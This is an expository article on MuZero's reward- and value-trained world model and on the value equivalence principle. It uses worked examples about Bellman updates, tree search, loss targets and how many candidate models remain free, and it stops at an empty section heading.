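# Value-equivalent world models in MuZero-style planning agents

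## Background: models, rewards and values in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a chess program, a robot arm controller or a video game player, can learn by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Some agents choose a move directly from what they see. Others plan by trying out possible moves in a learned model of their surroundings before they make one. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a planning agent whose model is unusual because it is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves rather than what the agent will see next. Anything else the model learns about the world is a by-product of learning to make those predictions.

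### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines a Markov decision process as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, a transition rule $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A *state* describes the situation at one moment fully enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. An *action* is a choice available to the agent. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and gives a *reward*, a single number such as the points scored on that move. The *discount* $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives $i$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^i$.

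A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. The *value function* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state, for an agent that follows the policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \;\big|\; \text{start in } s\,\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next move, $r_1$ is the reward for the move after it, and so on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the futures that the policy and the environment could produce together. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the value of every state.

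The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor of three squares and an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down one square at a time. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the game ends at either exit. With a discount of 0.9 and a policy of always moving down, the bottom square has a value of 1, the middle square 0.9 and the top square 0.81. If the agent instead chooses each direction with equal probability, the values fall to about 0.67, 0.38 and 0.17, so the value of a state depends on the policy.

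The values also depend on the discount $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$, only the bottom square has any value, because only the next reward counts. If $\gamma$ were 1, moving up from the middle square would have the same value as moving down, because the agent can still turn round and reach the rewarded exit later, so the values would not show which route is shorter.

### The Bellman operator

Summing over every possible future is a hopeless way to compute a value in any environment of interesting size. The Bellman operator avoids the long sum by looking one step ahead and trusting an existing estimate for the rest:

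$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot|s),\;S'\sim p(\cdot|s,A)}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is any estimate of the values, however inaccurate. The operator returns a new estimate, which is the reward for the next move plus the discounted old estimate for the state that move leads to. In Murphy's corridor, with the always-down policy, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an initial estimate of zero everywhere, the updates are as follows.

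| Applications of the operator | Top square | Middle square | Bottom square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first guess) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the second application, for instance, the middle square gets $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which is the zero reward for the move plus 0.9 times the bottom square's value of 1. A fourth application changes nothing, because the guess already equals the true value function. In general, repeated application of $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ converges to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess, and each application multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

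Each policy has its own operator. If the agent switches to the coin-tossing policy at the last row of the table, the middle square's next update is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8145$, and the estimates start to fall towards that policy's lower values. An agent looking for the best policy can replace the average over actions with a maximum, and the repeated updates then converge to the values of optimal play.

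The formula uses the transition rule only to average $v$ over the possible next states, so no other information about those states affects the update.

### What a world model is for

An agent rarely knows $r$ and $p$ in advance. *Model-free* methods estimate values directly from experience, while *model-based* methods learn approximations to $r$ and $p$ and compute with those. Grimm and colleagues define a model as such a pair of reward function and transition rule. Together with a discount, the pair defines a Bellman operator for every policy, including policies the agent has never tried.

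*World model* is the broader term for the learned part of an agent that predicts what follows from an action. Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that researchers now also apply the term to networks that have learned predictive regularities but have no separate dynamics function. MuZero's model is explicit because it has a dynamics function that can be run on its own, one action at a time.

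Oh gives two reasons for wanting a world model. First, real interaction can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and an agent with a model can rehearse inside it instead. Second, if the model describes how the environment behaves independently of any particular goal, the agent can keep the model when the task changes and replace only the reward. MuZero's model clearly works for rehearsal, but it is much less clear whether it could serve a second task, because it learned to predict only things that depend on the current task's reward.

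### Latent states

An agent playing a video game receives an image, which is an *observation* rather than a state. One frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, and it shows nothing off screen. Images are also very large. In Murphy's example, a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which an encoder compresses to closer to a thousand.

That compression produces a *latent state*, the vector of numbers that the agent's network uses to represent a situation. An *encoder* computes the latent state from recent observations. A *dynamics function* takes a latent state and an action and produces the next latent state. *Unrolling* the model means applying the dynamics function repeatedly without observing the environment again. This is how an agent looks several moves ahead before making the first one.

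The numbers in a latent state are unlabeled, so researchers need tools to find out what the state contains. A *decoder* is a network that learns to turn latent states back into observations, so its output is a picture a person can inspect. A *probe* is a small model that learns to predict one chosen fact, such as the position of the ball, from frozen latent states. Its accuracy indicates whether the states contain that fact in a readable form.

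### A game with a storm in the background

In a hypothetical game, the player steers a small ship between rocks while a film of a storm plays in the background. The storm affects neither the ship nor the score. The screen has 10,000 pixels, of which the ship and the rocks cover 100.

Dreamer, a family of agents, learns its world model largely from observations. Its training includes a *reconstruction loss*, which penalises every difference between the decoder's image and the actual image. Other terms train the model to predict the reward and to match its predicted latent state to the one the encoder computes after receiving the new image. If each wrong pixel adds one unit to the reconstruction loss, omitting the storm adds 9,900 and omitting the ship and the rocks adds 100, so a network too small to represent everything achieves a lower loss by keeping the storm.

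The arithmetic is exaggerated, but it illustrates a known problem called *objective mismatch*, in which the model's training objective differs from the purpose the agent uses the model for. Murphy gives the example of a model with limited capacity that learns to predict background pixels at the expense of small moving objects, because the background contributes more to the error. *TaskSense* (2026) describes the same imbalance in terms of the agent's decisions, which usually depend on a small fraction of what is in view.

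Suppose we now train a model only on reward and value. Its loss compares the rewards and values it predicts along a sequence of actions with the observed rewards and good estimates of the values. Forgetting the rocks increases this loss because collisions end the game, but forgetting the storm does not. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) chose this design for MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, and also trained the model to predict the choice of move. The latent state does not need to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the true state of the environment. According to *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), models in this family must match the cumulative reward along a trajectory, whether or not the latent states in between correspond to anything real. After MuZero, Grimm and colleagues formalized this idea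 as *value equivalence*.

MuZero broke with earlier practice. Its search runs entirely on latent states, with no decoder, and it reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. *VPFlow* (2026), which belongs to the same family, observes that many model-based methods still treat accurate state prediction as a prerequisite for planning. TaskSense takes a similar view, holding that an agent without a decoder gives up the generative model it needs for planning in imagination. MuZero is a counterexample, at least for planning by search.

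Reconstruction can also work. Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in 2019 that pixel-level models lagged well behind on Atari games, but Murphy notes that a later version of Dreamer outperformed humans on them. Reconstruction has more trouble when the background moves. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) trained Dreamer on three simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking figure. Dreamer did as well as two agents without decoders when the background was plain, but made no significant progress when natural video played behind the body. Li ran only three random seeds per task, which limits the evidence, though the gap was wide. One of the agents without a decoder, which learned to predict its own encoding of future observations, also failed, so removing the decoder is not enough by itself.

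Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, built a test world in which a geometric shape appears over random video. The agent's actions control the shape's form, size and colour, but its position jumps at random on every step and so predicts nothing. A probe could recover the position almost perfectly from DreamerV3's latent states, but information about the form, which did matter, was largely gone after 15 steps of unrolling. *Segment to Focus* (2026) found a similar effect in decoded images. A model with an ordinary reconstruction loss reproduced a distracting video down to the pixel, along with camera shake and random changes in the agent's colour. When the loss counted only a masked region around the agent, everything outside the mask became a vague texture.

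These experiments are good evidence that reconstruction forces a model to represent the storm. But none of them trained a MuZero-style agent, so they do not show that a model trained on value will discard it. The loss for such a model penalizes neither discarding the storm nor keeping it, as long as the latent state has room. Because the encoder receives the whole image, including the storm, traces of it may pass into the latent state.

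### The question

The storm's 9,900 pixels also follow a pattern. A front crosses the screen at a steady speed, so its position and speed would predict most of the picture for many frames ahead. A person watching the game would notice the front within seconds, and representing it would help a network learn to predict the screen. But the score never depends on the front. Does a model trained only on reward and value drop summaries of the world that other learners would keep?

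One reason to doubt that it does is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system, and that a wide variety of learners, human and artificial, will come to use approximately the same summaries.

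If the strong form of the hypothesis is true, a probe should find the speed of the front in MuZero's latent state, even though no reward ever depended on it. But the loss doesn't require the latent state to encode that speed, so the probe might find nothing, and the agent would play just as well.

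## How MuZero trains and searches with its model

The errors that training corrects determine whether MuZero's latent state includes the speed of the storm front. MuZero alternates between playing games, using its model to search ahead before each move, and training the model to fit records of earlier games. Schrittwieser and colleagues took the search from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi, which looked ahead using a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero has no simulator, so it looks ahead using only its learned model.

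### The three functions

The model consists of three neural functions, whose trainable weights together make up $\theta$:

$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t)\qquad\quad r^k,\,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k)\qquad\quad p^k,\,v^k=f_\theta(s^k)$$

The *representation function* $h$ is MuZero's encoder, and its output at the current time $t$ is the latent state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The *prediction function* $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy $p^k$ and a value $v^k$. The superscript is the number of imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three imagined actions.

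The function $g$ is deterministic, so the same latent state and action always give the same result. This suits chess better than a game with dice. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* later extended the method to chance events.

For Atari games, $h$ receives the last 32 frames, at 96 by 96 pixels, and the last 32 actions, because an action in Atari does not always have a visible effect. The resulting latent state has 256 grids of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers, a third as many as a single colour frame at that resolution. In Go it has 256 grids of 19 by 19, or 92,416 numbers, for a board with 361 points. The position and speed of a storm front are just two numbers, so a latent state of either size would have room for them.

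### One move, from observation to action

Suppose the ship from the storm game is approaching some rocks and can steer left, straight or right. MuZero runs $h$ once on the recent frames to get $s^0$, the root of a search tree. Every other node is a latent state that $g$ computes, and each branch is an action. For each branch, the search keeps a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ and a prior probability $P$, which comes from the policy output of $f$.

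The search then runs many *simulations*, 50 per move in Atari and 800 in board games. A simulation starts at the root and repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\bar Q_a+c(n)\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N_a}\qquad\text{where}\qquad c(n)=c_1+\log\frac{1+c_2+n}{c_2}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of visits to all the actions from the current node, and the subscript $a$ marks the numbers that belong to action $a$. The term $\bar Q$ is high for actions that have turned out well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus, which is large when the policy prior is high and shrinks as the search revisits the action. With the published constants, $c_1=1.25$ and $c_2=19{,}652$, the factor $c(n)$ stays between 1.25 and 1.29 for searches of up to 800 simulations. The bar over $Q$ means the search rescales values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the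 tree so far. Without this step, the values in a game that awards thousands of points would be so much larger than the bonus that the bonus would have little effect.

After ten simulations from the root, the scores for the ship might look like this:

| Action | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Rescaled value $\bar Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Straight | 0.3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
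| Right | 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The eleventh simulation therefore goes straight, although the policy prior was higher for left. The search has gone straight before, so it looks up the stored reward and latent state $s^1$ and applies the formula again from there. Suppose it now picks left, which it has not yet tried from $s^1$. It calls $g$ once to get a reward $r^2$ and a new latent state $s^2$, calls $f$ once to get a policy and value for $s^2$, and adds the new node to the tree.

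The simulation ends there, and MuZero passes the result back up the path. If the predicted rewards are $r^1=0$ and $r^2=1$, the value of the new node is 5 and the discount is 0.9, the return from the root is $0+0.9\times1+0.81\times5=4.95$. For each action on the path, MuZero adds one to the visit count and includes the return from that action onward in the average $Q$.

Suppose the 50 simulations end with 10 visits to left, 35 to straight and 5 to right. Dividing these counts by 50 gives the *search policy* $\pi_t$, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and MuZero draws its move from this distribution. As training goes on, MuZero raises the counts to a higher power before drawing, first 2 and later 4. With a power of 4, straight has a probability above 99%. The search also yields a value for the root, $\nu_t$, which combines the results of all the simulations.

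AlphaZero's simulator also ruled out illegal moves and stopped the search at the end of a game. MuZero checks legality only at the root. Deeper in the tree it relies on the policy output, which soon learns to give very low probability to moves that never occur in the training data. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the model learns to keep predicting the same value. So the tree may contain latent states that match no position in the real game, which does no harm as long as the values are right.

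### The loss and its targets

MuZero stores each game with its observations, actions and rewards, along with the policy and value that the search produced at every move. To train, it picks a moment $t$ from a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and unrolls the model along the next $K$ actions that the agent really took. In all the original experiments $K$ was 5. The loss, as Schrittwieser and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2020, is

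$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\,p_t^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},\,v_t^k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},\,r_t^k)+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each $\ell$ measures the gap between a target, written first, and a prediction. The reward sum starts at $k=1$ because no action precedes the root.

| Prediction | Target | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward $r_t^k$ | $u_{t+k}$ | The environment: the reward the agent received at that step |
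| Value $v_t^k$ | $z_{t+k}$ | The next $n$ real rewards, then the search's value estimate |
| Policy $p_t^k$ | $\pi_{t+k}$ | The visit counts of the search the agent ran at that step |

The value target is an *n-step return*:

$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n}$$

The value target adds up $n$ real rewards and uses the search value $\nu_{t+n}$ to estimate all later ones, which is known as *bootstrapping*. In Atari, $n$ was 10 and the discount was 0.997, so the search value had a weight of $0.997^{10}\approx0.97$. When rewards are sparse, the value target is mostly the agent's own earlier estimate, which real rewards gradually correct. With this discount, a reward 300 steps away still counts for about 40% of its size. Training the value output can therefore lead the latent state to encode information about the distant future, even though the model unrolls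 for only five steps.

Training is simpler for board games, where the value target is the final result (−1, 0 or 1) and there is no reward term. Atari scores vary widely from game to game, so there the network predicts roughly the square root of each reward and value, as a probability distribution over the whole numbers from −300 to 300.

The search usually finds better moves than the policy output alone, so using the search's choices as the policy target improves the policy output and gives the next search a better prior. To test how much this matters, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the training objective with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, on the game Ms. Pac-Man. With the same network size and amount of training, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

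### Which gradients shape the latent state

Training computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. For example, the error in the value predicted at step 3 passes back through $f$, then through three applications of $g$, and then through $h$. With $K=5$, the root latent state $s^0$ receives corrections only from six policy errors, six value errors and five reward errors. The targets are stored numbers, so no gradient passes back through the search.

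To keep these corrections in balance, MuZero divides the loss at each unrolled step by $K$ and halves the gradient each time it passes back through $g$. Errors from later steps therefore affect the encoder less.

No term in MuZero's loss compares a predicted latent state with a correct one. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning the dynamics implicitly. The dynamics function $g$ improves only because a bad latent state leads to bad predictions of reward, value or policy.

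The policy errors carry information that the other errors may lack. For example, a rock might be ahead on the left in one situation and on the right in another, with a good player going on to score the same in both. The value error at the root does not separate these situations because their values are identical. But the best moves differ, so the policy targets differ, and the two latent states must differ as well. Reward and value errors at later steps might also distinguish the situations, but each stored sequence contains only the one action the agent took at each step, while the policy target compares all the actions that the search considered.

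Policy targets can also preserve distinctions that have no bearing on the score. Suppose the ship can pass a rock on either side with equal success. The visit counts may still favour one side, because the prior influences the search when the values are equal. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) cites a supporting result that this kind of search in effect balances high value against staying close to the policy prior. To predict the visit counts, the latent state must then contain whatever the preference for one side depends on. Early in training the prior is close to arbitrary, so that preference could depend on the storm, and no reward or value error would correct it. This is a conjecture, but because it is possible, a storm feature in a latent state would not by itself be evidence for natural abstractions.

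MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that reruns the search on old games to get fresher targets, gives value errors a quarter of the weight it gives policy or reward errors in the training loss.

### What the loss leaves free

The loss doesn't require the latent state to reconstruct the observation or match the true state, and Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that it puts no other constraints on what the latent state means. In *MuZero*, a plain-language account of the method, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) compare this with deciding whether to take an umbrella. Knowing that the umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

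After two steps of play, MuZero has two latent states for the same moment, one unrolled from two steps earlier and one encoded from the new observation. The loss requires both to give good predictions but does not require them to be equal, so a probe that can find the rocks in encoded states may fail on unrolled ones. Later variants add training terms that make the two states more similar.

The loss also does not determine which coordinates the latent state uses. Tian and colleagues studied a MuZero-like method in a linear system with random noise, partial observations and a quadratic cost in place of a reward. They proved that learning to predict cumulative costs is enough to find a near-optimal controller, even from a single long run of data. But the cumulative cost there depends only on the length of the latent vector, which rotation does not change. If the dynamics function learns from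 one-step predictions, its output may therefore use different coordinates from the encoder's. Tian and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead as a remedy, so MuZero's five-step unrolling probably helps. Two separately trained agents could still store the same fact in different directions, in which case a researcher would have to train a new probe for each.

The proof also assumes that every part of the system's state eventually affects the cost. Under that assumption, cost prediction recovers the whole state, up to a rotation. The storm violates this assumption because it never affects the score, so the proof gives no reason to expect the latent state to include it.

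MuZero does restrict the range of the numbers. It rescales every latent state so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1:

$$s_{\text{scaled}}=\frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

*Min-max scaling* maps the entries of each latent state to the range 0 to 1, so (2, 4, 10) and (20, 40, 100) both become (0, 0.25, 1). This keeps the values bounded and puts them in the same range as the encoded actions that $g$ also receives. The scaling removes the vector's overall size and offset but preserves the relative spacing of its entries, so it does little to limit what the latent state can represent.

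The term $c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which penalizes large weights, slightly discourages the model from encoding the storm. A weight that only carried information about the storm into the latent state would increase this penalty without reducing any error, so training would slowly shrink it. This effect is probably weak because the encoder applies the same small filters across the whole image, and a filter that detects the edges of rocks will also respond to the edges of clouds.

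The loss also does not divide the latent state into parts for separate objects. According to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), standard MuZero-like agents still use one undivided vector or grid and train by unrolling for $K$ steps and predicting policy, value and reward. The paper introduces COMET, an agent that keeps the search but gives each object its own slot.

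### Forerunners

Several systems before MuZero learned a model by predicting value. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) built a planning procedure into a neural network. The network learned a small decision process so that repeated value updates inside it approximated the optimal values. The Predictron (2017) unrolled an abstract model and trained it so that its summed rewards matched the true value, but had no actions to choose between. TreeQN (2018) arranged its network as a search tree over possible actions.

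Schrittwieser and colleagues regard Value Prediction Networks (2017) as the closest precursor to MuZero. These networks learned a model that took real actions as input, and used a simple lookahead search to choose between them. They did not predict a policy, so only values guided their search. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes MuZero as the Predictron joined with self-play. This description captures the idea that MuZero and the Predictron share, but leaves out MuZero's policy prediction and tree search.

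These methods all aim to make planning in the abstract model give the same results as planning in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues later proved a link between a simplified form of MuZero's loss and one version of that aim.

### The original results

In 2019 Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero network for each of 57 Atari games and for Go, chess and shogi. MuZero's median Atari score was 2,041% of the human level, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which was model-free. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 games. Without being given the rules, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

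In Go, MuZero's learned model worked about as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even when search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move. In Atari, extra search improved play only slightly, with gains levelling off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well without search, using only its policy output. The researchers suggested that the Atari models were less accurate. If so, an agent can reach a very high score with a model that supports only limited planning.

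MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the human score was about 4,750. The game requires a long series of correct moves before the first reward. If the stored games contain no rewards, every reward target is zero and the value targets settle near zero too, so the model can fit them without representing anything about the rooms on the screen. The policy targets add little, because a search in which every value is equal mostly returns its own prior. A model trained to reconstruct the screen would still have to represent the rooms.

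## Value equivalence: what a model must reproduce

A MuZero agent that never finds a reward in Montezuma's Revenge can fit its training targets without representing the rooms on the screen. A year after MuZero, Grimm and colleagues proposed the general principle of value equivalence, under which a model may leave out anything that does not affect the value calculations the agent will use it for.

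### The definition

An agent that plans by value uses its model to compute Bellman updates. Each update takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state. Choose a set of policies, $\Pi$, and a set of functions of this kind, $\mathcal{V}$. For these choices, a model $\tilde m$ is *value equivalent* to a model $m$ when both give the same updates:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and every }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

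Here $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator of $m$ and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is that of $\tilde m$. The two updates must agree in every state. The functions in $\mathcal{V}$ can be any estimates that the planner might put into the operator, and need not be the true values of any policy.

Suppose an environment has four states, and $v$ gives them the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. After some action, each state is equally likely to come next, so the average next value is 1.5. A model with the same rewards predicts only the first and last states, with probability one half each. Its average is also 1.5, so it gives the same update as the environment.

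If a model predicts a single next state, that state only has to have the right value. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one rewarded goal, where the best achievable value of a square is $\gamma^d$ and $d$ is its distance from the goal. A model can predict the wrong square for a move and still value the move correctly, as long as the predicted square is as far from the goal as the true one. A wider range of goals would expose the mistake. In the geometric description given by *VPFlow*, a recent method based on the same principle, the predicted latent state has to lie on the correct *level set*, the set of all states that share one value.

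In the storm game, a state consists of the ship's situation and the storm's. Suppose a planner starts with a value estimate of zero for every state and takes the maximum over actions at each update. The first update returns the best immediate reward, which does not depend on the storm. The second adds a discounted average of the first update's values, which also does not depend on the storm, and the same holds for every later update. A model in which the storm stands still would therefore produce the same values and best moves as the true model. Grimm and colleagues proved a general version for sets of functions closed under Bellman updates.

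But the storm matters if a policy responds to it. For example, a policy might steer left when the front is on the left of the screen and right when it is on the right. The storm still exerts no force on the ship, but it now determines where the ship goes, so the policy's value function depends on the front's position and speed. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains that value function, the model with the motionless storm is no longer value equivalent to the true one. The details a model may leave out therefore depend on the chosen policies and functions as well as on the game.

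### Why larger sets admit fewer models

Each pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state that the model must satisfy. Enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can therefore rule out models but never add new ones. The true model satisfies every equation, so it is never ruled out.

If the sets include all policies and all value functions, only the true model is value equivalent. Under the policy that always chooses action $a$, if $v$ is zero everywhere, the Bellman update in state $s$ equals $r(s,a)$, so any equivalent model must have the right reward. If $v$ is 1 in a single state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere, the update equals $r(s,a)+\gamma\,p(s'|s,a)$, so the model must also have the right probability of reaching $s'$. Repeating this for every $s$, $a$ and $s'$ determines all the rewards and transition probabilities. A network too small to represent the true model therefore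 cannot satisfy all the equations.

A complete set contains infinitely many functions, but if two models have the same rewards, agreement on finitely many of these functions can guarantee agreement on all of them. Suppose the models agree on $v_1$ and $v_2$. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so they also agree on $3v_1-2v_2$ and on every other weighted sum of the two. The set of all such sums is the *linear span* of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Requiring agreement on another function in the span rules out no further models. In an environment with $|S|$ states, any $|S|$ linearly independent functions span every possible function.

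This result requires the model's rewards to equal the environment's, a condition Grimm and colleagues omit. Otherwise, a model could overstate a reward by 1 and understate the discounted next value by 1. These errors cancel for $v$ but not for $2v$, because only the second error doubles.

Policies combine similarly. In each state, the update for a policy is an average of the updates for the individual actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action. It is therefore enough to consider one policy for each action, which always takes that action, to cover every policy.

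A designer can use these results to choose which functions to train on. If an agent computes its value estimates as weighted sums of fixed features, a model that is value equivalent for those features is as good as any other for that agent. For example, an agent might group states into clusters and give all the states in a cluster the same value. Its model must predict the right probability of landing in each cluster, but need not predict the right state within the cluster. If none of the features depends on the storm, no weighted sum of them does either, so training on more of these sums will never require the model to predict the storm.

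### Counting what stays free

Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly the choice of model narrows. They take the rewards as known and count the free numbers in the transition rule. For each state and action, the rule contains $|S|$ probabilities that sum to one, so it has $(|S|-1)|S||A|$ free numbers in total, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Given $m$ policies and $k$ functions, with no redundant members in either set, the number of free dimensions is at most

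$$|S|\,\big(|S||A|-mk\big)$$

With 4 states and 2 actions, the transition rule starts with $3\times4\times2=24$ free numbers. Let $\Pi$ contain $m=2$ policies, one for each action, and add four functions one at a time:

| Number of functions $k$ | Function added | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 × (8 − 2) = 24 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 2, 3) | 4 × (8 − 4) = 16 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 4, 9) | 4 × (8 − 6) = 8 |
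| 4 | (0, 1, 8, 27) | 4 × (8 − 8) = 0 |

The constant function rules out no model, because its average is 1 under any probabilities. The second function fixes the average next value, which is 1.5 if all four states are equally likely. The model that predicts only the first and last states also gives 1.5. The third function rules it out, because its average under that model is 4.5 instead of 3.5. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 match the averages of the first three functions exactly, and only the fourth function rules them out, with an average of 8.7 instead of 9.

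The bound is exact here because some linear combination of the functions is a nonzero constant. The derivation of the bound ignores the condition that probabilities sum to one, but matching a constant function already enforces it. If no combination is constant, the condition adds an equation, and one, two and three functions leave 16, 8 and 0 free dimensions respectively. Both counts assume that every transition has a probability above zero. If some probabilities are zero, fewer models may remain, because some of the alternatives would need negative probabilities.

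Since the formula contains the product $mk$, each new function constrains the model more when there are more policies to combine it with. If $\Pi$ contained only the policy that always takes the first action, all four functions would still leave 12 dimensions free, because the model could predict anything after the second action.

### Value-aware model learning

The idea of judging a model by its effect on values is older than the name value equivalence. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that estimating the full transition probabilities is "an overkill", because it ignores the decision problem that the agent has to solve. Their alternative, *value-aware model learning*, measures the error of a model $\tilde p$ after action $a$ in state $s$ as

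$$\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\;\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'|s,a)-\tilde p(s'|s,a)\big)\,v(s')\Big|^2$$

The sum is the model's error in the average next value. The maximum selects the function in $\mathcal{V}$ with the largest error, so a low loss means the error is small whichever of these functions the planner uses.

The maximum makes the loss hard to minimise, so Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, replaced the maximum with the planner's current value estimate. If planning starts from the immediate rewards, the first update only needs a model that predicts the average next reward correctly. The second update needs a model that correctly predicts the average of the estimate the first update produced. The agent can therefore fit a new model before each update, and each model only has to predict the average of one function correctly.

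Farahmand proved that, with enough data, each fitted model does about as well as the best model in its class. The models' errors can still build up over repeated updates, and the bound on the final policy multiplies them by a factor that includes $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. At MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, that expression exceeds 200,000, so the theorem guarantees very little for games with distant rewards.

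Grimm and colleagues, who include Barreto, credit Farahmand's work and describe their own as complementary. Farahmand's theorems address how well an agent can learn such a model from data, while the value-equivalence results describe which models would be acceptable.

### What maximum likelihood can miss

Researchers more commonly fit a transition model by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. With unlimited data and a large enough model, this recovers the true transition rule, which is value equivalent for any policies and functions. Farahmand also points out that a model close to the truth in likelihood must be close in its Bellman updates. The reverse does not hold, because if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only constant functions, even a very inaccurate transition model gives perfect updates.

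The choice of loss therefore matters most when the model is too small to represent the environment exactly. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state environment. Entering state 1 gives a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so they have the same value. In state 1 the agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, which lead to the three states with different probabilities. The model has only one adjustable number for each action, the probability $\theta$ of moving to state 2, and it divides the rest equally between states 1 and 3.

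The following table uses a slightly altered version of their example. Each entry lists the probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3.

| Model | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalent | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The best action is $a$ because it is more likely to return to state 1. The likelihood is highest when $\theta$ equals the true probability of state 2, so for action $a$ maximum likelihood sets $\theta=0.4$. This leaves a probability of only 0.3 for state 1, and the planner wrongly prefers $b$. Setting $\theta=0$ gives very inaccurate probabilities for states 2 and 3, but the two states have equal values, so the errors cancel and every value is correct. The class therefore contains a value-equivalent model, but maximum likelihood does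 not select it because it uses the model's only parameter to distinguish between two states of equal value.

In the original example, action $a$ returns to state 1 with probability 0.6, but models in the class can assign state 1 a probability of at most 0.5. Minimizing the value-equivalence loss gives 0.5, which is still enough to make the planner choose $a$. Maximum likelihood again leads it to choose $b$, so the agent earns a reward on 62.5% of its moves instead of 71%.

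### Tests with limited models

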